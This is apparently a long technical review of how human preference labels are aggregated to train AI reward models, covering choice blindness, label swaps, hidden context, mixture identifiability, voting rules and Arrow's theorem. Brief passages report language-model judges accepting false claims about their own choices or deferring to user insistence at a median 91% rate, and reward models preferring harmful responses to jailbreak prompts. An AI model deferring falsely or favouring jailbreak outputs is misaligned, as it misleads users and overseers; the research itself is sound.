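Another test is whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer on a new page and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

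In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant did not report the swap. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and have also found it in choices between faces and in moral opinions. The reasons that participants gave are more informative:

| Reason given | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 |
| Fits the answer they originally chose | 69 |
| Fits the substituted answer | 42 |
| Too vague to trace to either answer | 71 |

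In only 21% of the trials, participants clearly defended the answer they had rejected. In another 35%, the reason they gave still fit their original choice. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence doesn't always mean that participants failed to notice.

Participants who didn't report a swap may simply have forgotten the text or not bothered to complain. A person can have a real preference between two answers while reading them and forget the wording soon afterwards. Wu didn't show participants the pairs again, so we don't know how many would have made the same choice. In ordinary annotation the developer records the original choice, so the result also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong.

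The study gives developers a reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. If people can justify an answer they rejected, a plausible reason isn't good evidence that a choice reflects a preference. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swaps influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. This suggests that people work out what they want partly from what they believe they chose.

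Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. When calmly told that they had chosen the other answer, nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. But the models' original choice and reasoning were still in context. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasoning, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. The rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 52%.

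In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but insisted that the other answer was much better. The models deferred at a median rate of 91%. This shows that their stated preferences are easy to change, but a model that defers to the user may still have had a consistent basis for its first choice. None of the 15 models is among today's strongest, so the rates may be out of date.

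### Training on labels without preferences

Many labels can fail to reflect preferences without lowering a reward model's accuracy much. Wu randomly swapped labels in the 160,800 comparisons that Revel and colleagues also studied, then trained two reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. This gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

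Like symmetric flips, random swaps shrink a majority without reversing it. If people pick A 70% of the time and we randomly swap 16% of the labels, A still wins about 64% of the time, but its lead in the Bradley–Terry score falls from 0.85 to 0.56. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the score gap narrows.

The weaker signal still made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased, and it disappeared at 50%, when the labels no longer contained any information. The models trained on corrupted labels gave their picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, so those scores could not be used to detect the problem.

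Labels that carry no information can still produce a biased reward. With half the labels swapped, the smaller model's scores still tended to increase with answer length (a rank correlation of 0.39). So if judges had no preference between two answers and picked at random, training could still favour the longer one.

### Letting a language model flag biased choices

Random swaps don't represent judges who share a bias, since a shared bias can reverse a majority. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for such biases by asking a language model to estimate the probability D that a choice reflects one. Instead of using the same β, the consistency parameter in Boltzmann rationality, for every judgement, they set

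β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. A choice that looks sound has a β near 1 and a strong influence on the reward. One that looks biased has a β near 0 and hardly any influence.

D depends on which answer the person chose, so votes for A and votes for B can have different weights. In the running example, A gets the higher score only if

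0.7 × β for votes for A > 0.3 × β for votes for B

Suppose the flagging model flags votes for A as possibly reflecting a length bias and gives them a β of 0.2, while votes for B have a β of 1. The fitted reward then puts B ahead by about 1.06, even though A won 70% of the comparisons. If the model flagged the votes for B instead, A would lead by more than it would if every vote had a β of 1. With unequal values of β, the formula's probabilities of choosing A and choosing B don't add up to one, so the formula is better understood as a rule for weighting votes than as a model of how people choose.

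The flagging model therefore substitutes for an anchor, and the result depends on whether it correctly identifies which choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues tested their method on questions with known answers. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

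In one experiment, simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, a language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time on the larger of two datasets. Standard training reduced this to 1.8%, while the proposed method raised it to 67.6%.

Horter and colleagues also used known answers to set up the method. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the flagging model was systematically wrong, and reversed its outputs there. They chose k and θ to separate correct choices from biased ones on validation questions. Compared with standard training, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the flagging model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

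The Linda problem has a logically correct answer, but no similar standard establishes when someone is wrong to prefer a longer or more flattering answer. A developer would have to decide when such a preference is wrong before labelling the first 20 examples. Leaving the decision to the language model wouldn't make it neutral, since Horter and colleagues note that such models pick up cognitive biases from human data.

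Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for errors of logic, which most people would probably want to correct once they understood them, but less convincing for framing effects, where experiments don't show which of the two choices is the mistake.

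The defence also assumes that people have a true preference underneath the bias. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) describe the same assumption in proposals for governments and businesses to "nudge" people towards the choices they would make if they weren't systematically biased. If people construct their preferences while answering, a flagging model helps determine the new preference rather than restoring an earlier one.

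Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors who explain treatments help to construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously without dominating them. A developer could follow this advice by showing judges why the model flagged their choice and letting them reconsider, instead of reducing its weight without telling them. The explanation would influence their second answer, but the judges would still make the decision.

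## Anonymous comparisons from people who want different things

Even if every annotator has a stable preference and reports it correctly, a developer who pools their votes may not be able to recover what the annotators want. Pooled data show which answer won each comparison but not who chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the learner's data. This includes the annotator's identity, the criteria they applied, the day of the week and any random slip.

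Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by 0.1 and 20% better off by 5. The average benefit is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant.

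### Why standard training returns a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average rate at which an answer beats the others. To see why, suppose that judges see every pair equally often, and let p(A, b) be the share of judgements in which A beats another answer b. Changing A's score changes the training loss at a rate proportional to

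sum over every other answer b of [σ(u(A) − u(b)) − p(A, b)]

At the best fit this sum is zero, so A's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed average. The same is true of every answer. If one answer has a higher score than another, the model predicts that it does better against every opponent, so its average win rate must be higher too. Ranking answers by score is therefore the same as ranking them by average win rate.

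This explains why B got the highest fitted score in Xing's example, although A beat both other answers. B's average win rate was 64%, compared with about 60% for A.

If people always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings. An answer that someone ranks last gets the same percentile whether they find it slightly worse than the others or disastrous. Borda count therefore gives little extra weight to strong preferences, and *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion in standard training. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this may sometimes be an advantage, because following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

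The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context shifts each answer's reward independently, with every shift drawn from the same distribution (subject to a mild condition on its shape). This is a reasonable assumption about random errors of judgement, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where a student's income affects one answer much more than the others. The assumption implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Comparison data can be tested for this pattern, but passing the test doesn't confirm the assumption, because a population divided between one ranking and its reverse can also pass.

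Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in the Anthropic comparisons that Revel and colleagues also studied. Annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the pooled data doesn't see which criterion they used. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response:

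| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. The drop correctly indicates that the pooled data contain more hidden context, but not what kind. These models treat every inconsistency as variation in reward, so random slips would also lower the percentage.

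The distributions were still useful. When the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its distribution, the models preferred the harmful response for only 13% or 20% of the jailbreaks, depending on the form of the distribution. Agreement about helpfulness was about 66%.

### Why the average reward is not identified

Average reward is a natural target for a single model that has to serve everyone, but the votes don't determine it. In the running example, A wins 70% of judgements if everyone favours it by 0.85. It also wins 70% if 75% of people favour it by 2.64 and the other 25% favour B by 10:

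0.75 × σ(2.64) + 0.25 × σ(−10) = 0.75 × 0.933 + 0.25 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.70

The average reward is then higher for B, because 0.75 × 2.64 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.52. If the opponents favoured B by 20 instead of 10, the vote would hardly change but the average would fall to −3.02. Very strong supporters could similarly raise the average, so its identified set is the entire number line.

These sums also assume that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. But under Bradley–Terry, someone who chooses erratically appears to care less than someone who chooses consistently. Treating the units as equal is a normative assumption that no comparison data can test.

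Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if there are at least two answers and two types of user, no algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can be guaranteed to find the ranking by average reward more often than chance. They assume that users of the same type share a reward function, and that the probability of choosing an answer varies continuously with its reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that the average reward is not identified when people always choose the answer they prefer, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had extended this to people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

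One proof works by dilution. We start with a population in which everyone favours A by 0.85, then make 99% of people indifferent and multiply the preferences of the remaining 1% by 100. The average is still 0.85, but A's share of the vote falls from 70% to 50.5%. Diluting further brings the share as close to 50% as we like. We can do the same to a population that favours B, so no fixed number of votes is enough to tell the two populations apart.

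Another proof, inspired by Procaccia and colleagues, keeps the vote the same. Suppose there are two equally large types, one of which picks A 95% of the time and the other 45% of the time. A still gets 70% of the vote, but the average reward now favours it by 1.37 instead of 0.85. If we knew that there were exactly two types of equal size, A's majority would at least show that A has the higher average reward, because σ(x) + σ(y) is greater than 1 only when x + y is positive. But we still wouldn't know how far ahead A is, and we would need to learn the sizes of the types from some other source.

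### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

Even with two equal types, standard training can get the ranking wrong. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y has the highest average and beats X with 50.2% of the vote. But X does better than Y against Z, winning 57.5% of the time compared with 52.0%. If the developer samples X and Y equally often and Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers, Y gets the highest fitted score. If Z makes up 4%, X does, although nobody's preferences have changed and Z is nobody's favourite. Collecting more data with the same sampling would not correct this.

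To see how often this might happen, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's reward for every option from the share of the group that chose it, and calculated how the Borda ranking would change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others. The ranking could change on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough.

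In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When political groups were sampled equally, the third of the four options had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the sampling changed which option had the highest Borda count.

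The analysis shows that groups' opinions often differ enough for sampling to matter. The researchers simulated the comparisons and searched for frequencies that would change the result, so the analysis doesn't show that 20% of rankings in real feedback datasets are wrong. In addition, many survey options, including the ones about electric vehicles, describe the respondent rather than alternatives that a developer would choose between for everyone.

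### What a 70% majority leaves open

Average reward depends on how strongly people feel, but anonymous votes leave simpler questions open too. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of disagreement could lie behind a given majority. In their model, a judge may want A, want B or want neither, which covers ties, refusals and answers that the judge can't compare. If the form requires a choice, a judge who wants neither flips a fair coin. Three quantities describe the population:

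- The directional preference μ is the share of judgements that favour A minus the share that favour B.
- The non-binary mass α is the share that favour neither.
- The lasting disagreement τ is the variance between judges of m, where m is one judge's own directional preference.

A's share of the votes is (1 + μ)/2, so 70% means that μ is 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes reveal nothing else. In the running example, α and τ can take any non-negative values with

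α ≤ 0.6 and τ ≤ 0.84 − α

The limits follow from what is possible for one judge. A judge who wants neither answer with probability a has an m between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Averaging over judges, μ can't exceed 1 − α, so α is at most 0.6. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is no larger than the absolute value of m, which is at most 1 − a. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², or 0.16, which gives the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point within the limits, including these four:

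| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge wants A 70% of the time and B 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of judges always want A, 30% always want B | 0 | 0.84 |
| Every judge wants A 40% of the time and otherwise neither | 0.6 | 0 |
| 40% of judges always want A, 60% never want either | 0.6 | 0.24 |

A developer might average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different people in the second, and ask for more information in the third. No method that uses only the anonymous votes can reliably choose among these three approaches.

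The limit on α depends on the assumption that judges who prefer neither answer are equally likely to pick either one. If they instead pick the longer answer 70% of the time, α could be 1, meaning that no judge has a preference.

### What repeated judgements and abstentions reveal

We can find τ by asking each judge twice. If we count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, a judge's average vote is m, because the coin flips average zero. If a judge's two votes are independent of each other, their product averages m². Averaging this over judges gives the mean of m², and subtracting μ² leaves τ.

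By the same calculation, τ is twice the difference between how often two different judges disagree and how often one judge disagrees with themselves. With a 70% majority, two different judges disagree 42% of the time. In the previous section's example, 23% of judges changed their answer when asked again, so τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.23) = 0.38, and α is at most 0.84 − 0.38 = 0.46. The two accounts in that example are the two ends of the range.

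Letting judges abstain would distinguish the two accounts. If people abstain exactly when they want neither answer, the share who abstain is α, which is 46% in the account where some judges have no preference and zero in the other. A developer can't learn τ from abstentions alone, so learning all three quantities requires both kinds of data.

Both methods depend on how judges behave. If judges remember and repeat their first answer, the estimate of τ will be too high. Suppose each judge picks A at random with probability 70%, but half of the judges remember their first vote and repeat it. Only 21% will change their answer, so we would estimate a τ of 0.42 when the true value is zero. Abstentions can mislead in both directions, because people without an opinion may answer anyway and people with one may abstain to save effort.

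Comparing forced votes with optional ones is a partial check. Under the model, the gap between the shares choosing A and B is 0.4 whether or not people can abstain. If A's lead shrinks when abstaining is allowed, some people without a preference may have been picking the longer answer.

Using repeats also takes a lot of data. Suppose we want to know, with 95% confidence, whether α and τ for one question are above or below certain thresholds, and each is at least 0.1 away from its threshold. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 judgements with abstention allowed. Such guarantees are conservative, and in their simulations 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough to classify most questions correctly. However, all the simulated judges followed the model.

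A large τ doesn't show that people have different values, because lasting habits also contribute to it.

### Using linked judgements to estimate the average reward

Repeated judgements measure lasting disagreement, but they may still not show which answer has the higher average reward. The last two populations below are almost indistinguishable even when every judge votes twice:

| | No disagreement | Strong opponents | Strong supporters |
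|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A | 100%, by 0.85 | 75%, by 2.64 | 64%, by 10 |
| Favour B | None | 25%, by 10 | 36%, by 1.7 |
| Pick A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick A both times | 49% | 65% | 65% |
| Average reward favours | A by 0.85 | B by 0.5 | A by 5.8 |

A third vote from each judge would help tell the second and third populations apart, since 61% of judges would pick A all three times in the second and 64% in the third. But the size of the average depends on the strongest preferences, which are hard to measure. Someone who favours B by 10 picks A about once in 22,000 judgements, and someone who favours B by 20 about once in 485 million. Comparisons with intermediate answers could make strong preferences easier to measure if the same people judged them all, because score differences add up under Bradley–Terry.

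Shirali and colleagues use linked judgements for a more modest purpose. Their method needs only pairs of judgements by the same person, which can be about different questions. From these they train a model to predict how often one person will make both of two choices, and use it to estimate how much people's rewards vary. They then adjust the predicted vote:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × variance

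Here d is the average difference in reward, and σ″ describes how the logistic function curves. When people disagree, the vote is usually closer to 50% than σ(d) is, and the second term accounts for this.

The approximation works best when people's rewards are close together. For the population with strong opponents, the variance of the reward difference is about 30, but the formula gives about 3 even with the correct average. In a simulation with three user types, standard training favoured a compromise between them, while the adjusted method moved towards the answers with the highest average reward. The adjusted method worked better with a larger adjustment than the theory prescribes, which suggests the approximation was too weak there as well.

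### Choosing the best of three answers

Another option is to show each judge three answers and ask for the best one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, explain why this can reveal things that pairwise comparisons can't. They assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50/50, however strongly people care.

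For example, suppose that half of the judges like long answers and half like short ones. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, a third of judges will pick the medium one if length hardly matters to them. If each step up in length is worth 1 to those who like long answers and −1 to the others, 24% will pick it. If each step is worth 2 and −2 instead, only 12% will. The medium answer's share therefore shows how much judges care about length, which comparing any two of these answers would not.

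Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. Given enough people, one choice among three answers from each of them identifies the whole distribution of weights, including the average, under four conditions:

- Rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and the noise in people's choices follows the same form as in Bradley–Terry.
- The features of each answer vary continuously in every direction around zero.
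- People's weights are independent of which answers they see.
- Extremely large weights are sufficiently rare.

A developer can satisfy the third condition by assigning questions at random. The fourth is harder to check because it concerns people who may be too rare to appear in a sample. If everyone shared a bias towards length, it would still appear as a weight on length.

The gain from three-way choices may be small in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each person. Their method estimates the types and trains a language model for each. Its accuracy in predicting the preferences of the two opposite types rose from 52% and 55% with pairs to 58% with three-way choices, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. When the researchers supplied the true types and plenty of data,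 accuracy was 71% to 77%. Three-way choices helped the opposite types most, as the theory predicted, but left most of the gap between their accuracy and that range.

Pairs can also identify one person's weights if that person judges enough varied pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

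### Mixtures with a fixed number of types

The impossibility results allow any number of user types. If we assume there are only two, anonymous pairs can be enough. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider two types who each follow Bradley–Terry and compare the same set of answers. They prove that, with at least five answers, the win rates almost always determine the size of both types and all their scores. The average reward is then identified too, if we accept that the two types' units are comparable.

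Four answers are too few to identify two types because they give six win rates for seven unknowns. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and two types have 2n − 1 unknowns, so five answers give ten rates for nine unknowns. Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove that five are enough. If people choose among three answers at a time, or rank them all, four answers are enough.

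"Almost always" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if we drew the scores and shares at random from a continuous distribution. Zhang and colleagues call these exceptions pathological, but one of them is the population that Chidambaram and colleagues describe, in which two equally large types want opposite things. People divided over a controversial topic may come close to this, and separating the types would then take a very large number of votes.

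The assumption that there are exactly two types matters a great deal. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example in which half of the population ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If judges rank at most three answers at a time, the results are the same as when half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. With a 70/30 split, these two populations would give different results, but the first would still give the same results as a population with four types, in which 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer C to D, and the two preferences are independent. Learning how the same person votes on both pairs would distinguish the two-type population from the four-type one.

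Longer rankings can identify more types. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining answer. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers do not always identify k types, by constructing two different sets of k types that produce the same rankings. Three types may therefore require rankings of at least six answers. In *MoPLEx*'s simulations, methods that used only pairs did no better than guessing when there were three or four types.

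Judges don't always have to rank every answer. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that, with two types of judge and at least four answers, collecting everyone's top three is enough. A combination of top-two rankings and pairwise comparisons is also enough, as is a combination of choices from sets of two, three and four answers.

Five answers give ten win rates. A model with two types has nine unknowns, which leaves one rate to check the model. If the check fails, we might add a third type, but the model would then have 14 unknowns, too many for ten rates to determine.

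### Labels from every user type

If the developer knows everyone's type, the average reward can be identified without guessing the number of types from the votes. Shirali and colleagues study panels that contain one person of each type, all judging the same pair. Suppose that the types are equally large and follow Bradley–Terry, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the amounts by which they favour A. A person who favours A by d picks it with odds of exp(d) to 1. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are the product of these individual odds:

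P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …)

The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of types, is the average reward difference. In the population with strong opponents, a panel has three people who favour A by 2.64 and one who favours B by 10. Their reward differences sum to 7.92 − 10 = −2.08, and dividing by four gives −0.52, the correct average. If everyone favoured A by 0.85, the same calculation would give 0.85.

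The drawback is that only about one panel in 3,000 would be unanimous in the population with strong opponents, so the developer would discard nearly all of the data.

Shirali and colleagues prove that some direct alignment methods can't avoid this. These methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train a language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. The theorem covers those whose training loss depends on the two answers only through the probabilities that the model and its starting version assign to them. With more than three types, any such loss that is guaranteed to find the best model given unlimited data must ignore every panel whose members disagree. Roughly, this is because the model represents only the average reward, while the frequency of a split vote also depends on how the rewards differ between types.

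They tested the unanimous-panel method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. They measured how often the trained models agreed with the average reward:

| Training labels | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random user per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous panels | 93.9% | 71.7% |

To get a unanimous label for every pair, the researchers simulated new votes from the three users until all three agreed. The method therefore improved on standard training with the same number of training pairs but more judgements. A developer with a fixed budget for annotators might do better with standard training on more pairs.

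A developer can use all the votes by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results. This takes more computing power and memory, and the developer still has to know who belongs to which type. Political leaning, which Shirali and colleagues used for the Pew surveys, is easy to record, but people with the same politics can want very different answers. The developer would then be pooling their votes within the type, and the type's reward would be no better identified than the whole population's.

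## Which collective preference is the target

Even a developer who knows exactly how every person ranks every answer has to combine those rankings to train a single model, and the right way to combine them depends on why people disagree. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) contrasts two views of voting. On the first, some answers really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones. On the second, people want different things, and voting is a way to find a compromise.

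In the running example, the explanation based on slips fits the first view, and the one based on a divided population fits the second. Both views can apply to the same pair, for instance if A gives more accurate tax advice in a tone that some people dislike.

### Majorities as evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if there is a right answer, a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. Suppose three judges are each independently right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With 11 judges this rises to 92%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and 25% with 11.

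This result is the Condorcet jury theorem. Grofman, Owen and Feld list its assumptions in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*: judges vote independently and are equally accurate, exactly one of two options is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before the vote. For a majority to be more accurate than a single judge, judges must also do better than chance. Votes on one question can't show that they do, because response length could have misled most of the judges.

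In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible because they think it rests on unjustified premises. They also see a tension between independence and competence. For example, people often become competent by learning from the same sources, and then share those sources' mistakes. A bias that all judges share, such as one towards longer responses, breaks independence in the same way.

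### Each voting rule assumes a kind of error

With two answers, following the majority makes sense for any accuracy above one half. With three or more, we also need to know what kind of mistakes judges make. Suppose ten judges rank three answers:

- six rank them A, C, B
- one ranks them C, A, B
- three rank them C, B, A.

As in the running example, 70% prefer A to B. A also beats C by six votes to four, but no judge ranks C last. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so C gets 14 points, A 13 and B 3.

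A maximum-likelihood estimator chooses the answer that would make these votes most probable. Its choice depends on the noise model:

| How judges err | Answer more likely to be best |
|---|---|
| They rank the best answer first half the time, and otherwise put it second or last equally often | A, by 4 to 1 over C |
| They are twice as likely to rank the best answer first as second, and second as last | C, by 2 to 1 over A |
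| They compare each pair separately and get it right 70% of the time | A, by 5 to 1 over C |
| They compare each pair separately and get it right 51% of the time | C, by a slight margin over A |

Under the first noise model, the maximum-likelihood estimator is plurality voting, which counts only first places. Under the second, it is the Borda count, because each extra point doubles an answer's likelihood. Conitzer and Sandholm use this construction to prove that every rule that awards points by position is the maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model.

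The last two rows use Condorcet's model. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. But Young also shows that an answer that beats every other by a majority is not always the most likely to be best, and that the Borda count is sometimes a better guide. That happens here when judges are right only 51% of the time.

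A developer who assumes the wrong kind of error can therefore choose the wrong answer, and more votes may only make the developer more confident in it. With a thousand votes in the same proportions, A would be almost certain under the first model and C under the second.

The data can be evidence against a noise model. Under the first model, if A is best, judges are equally likely to rank B and C in either order, so all ten would rank C above B in only about one vote in a thousand. But we could then change the noise model and keep the voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model.

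Assuming that judges err independently is more restrictive. Under this assumption, if two groups of judges separately favor the same answer, their combined votes must favor it too. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, violates this requirement. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, one answer wins in each of two groups of 13 voters but is eliminated first when the groups vote together.

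We can use a rule that passes this test without believing that votes are estimates. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model if and only if it maximises total utility for some way of assigning utilities to votes. The two are equivalent because multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, which can serve as utilities. We can therefore defend the Borda count by assuming either that judges make the second kind of error in the table or that people get two units of utility from their first choice and one from their second.

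### Arrow's theorem

If votes are accurate reports of conflicting wants, no theory of error can tell us how to combine them. Suppose three people rank the answers as follows:

- the first ranks them A, B, C
- the second ranks them B, C, A
- the third ranks them C, A, B.

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting gives no best answer because each option loses to another.

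In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that we might want a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
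- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two answers, no procedure meets all five.

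Majority voting fails the second condition, and the Borda count fails the fifth. In the ten-judge example, suppose the six judges who ranked the answers A, C, B now rank them A, B, C. A now has 13 points, B has 9 and C has 8, so A moves ahead of C even though no judge has changed their mind about A and C.

Knowing everyone's ranking perfectly therefore doesn't determine a collective preference. With the original ten rankings, the collective prefers A to C under majority voting and C to A under the Borda count. In the earlier failures of identification, the target had a definite value that the data couldn't reveal. Here, the target has no definite value until someone chooses a rule for combining the rankings. Basse and Bojinov's definition requires a function that maps each state of the world to the quantity of interest, and without a rule that function doesn't exist, so the data can't identify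 a collective preference.

Sometimes we lose little by no longer requiring the procedure to handle every possible set of rankings. For example, if the answers differ only in length, and everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their own ideal length, majority voting doesn't produce cycles. But answers usually differ in several ways at once.

### What utilities would add

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include utilities and comparisons between people. Suppose the three people in the cycle have these utilities:

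| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Third person | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Totals always produce a ranking, here B, A, C, and the ranking of any two answers depends only on people's utilities for those two. But if we double the third person's utilities, which doesn't change that person's ranking, the totals become 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2, and C wins. Adding utilities therefore avoids Arrow's theorem only if different people's utilities are on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

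### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Suppose we accept a common scale and aim for the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far short a method can fall if it is given only comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the utility that was achievable.

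They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency parameter, β. If people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

Some loss of utility is then unavoidable. Suppose that 19% of users value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair splits about 50/50. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the comparisons don't identify A. With many answers, any method will probably choose one of the others, giving users less than half of A's average utility.

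Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. If each user makes several comparisons, the limit still applies to methods that give little or no weight to an answer that loses to all the others.

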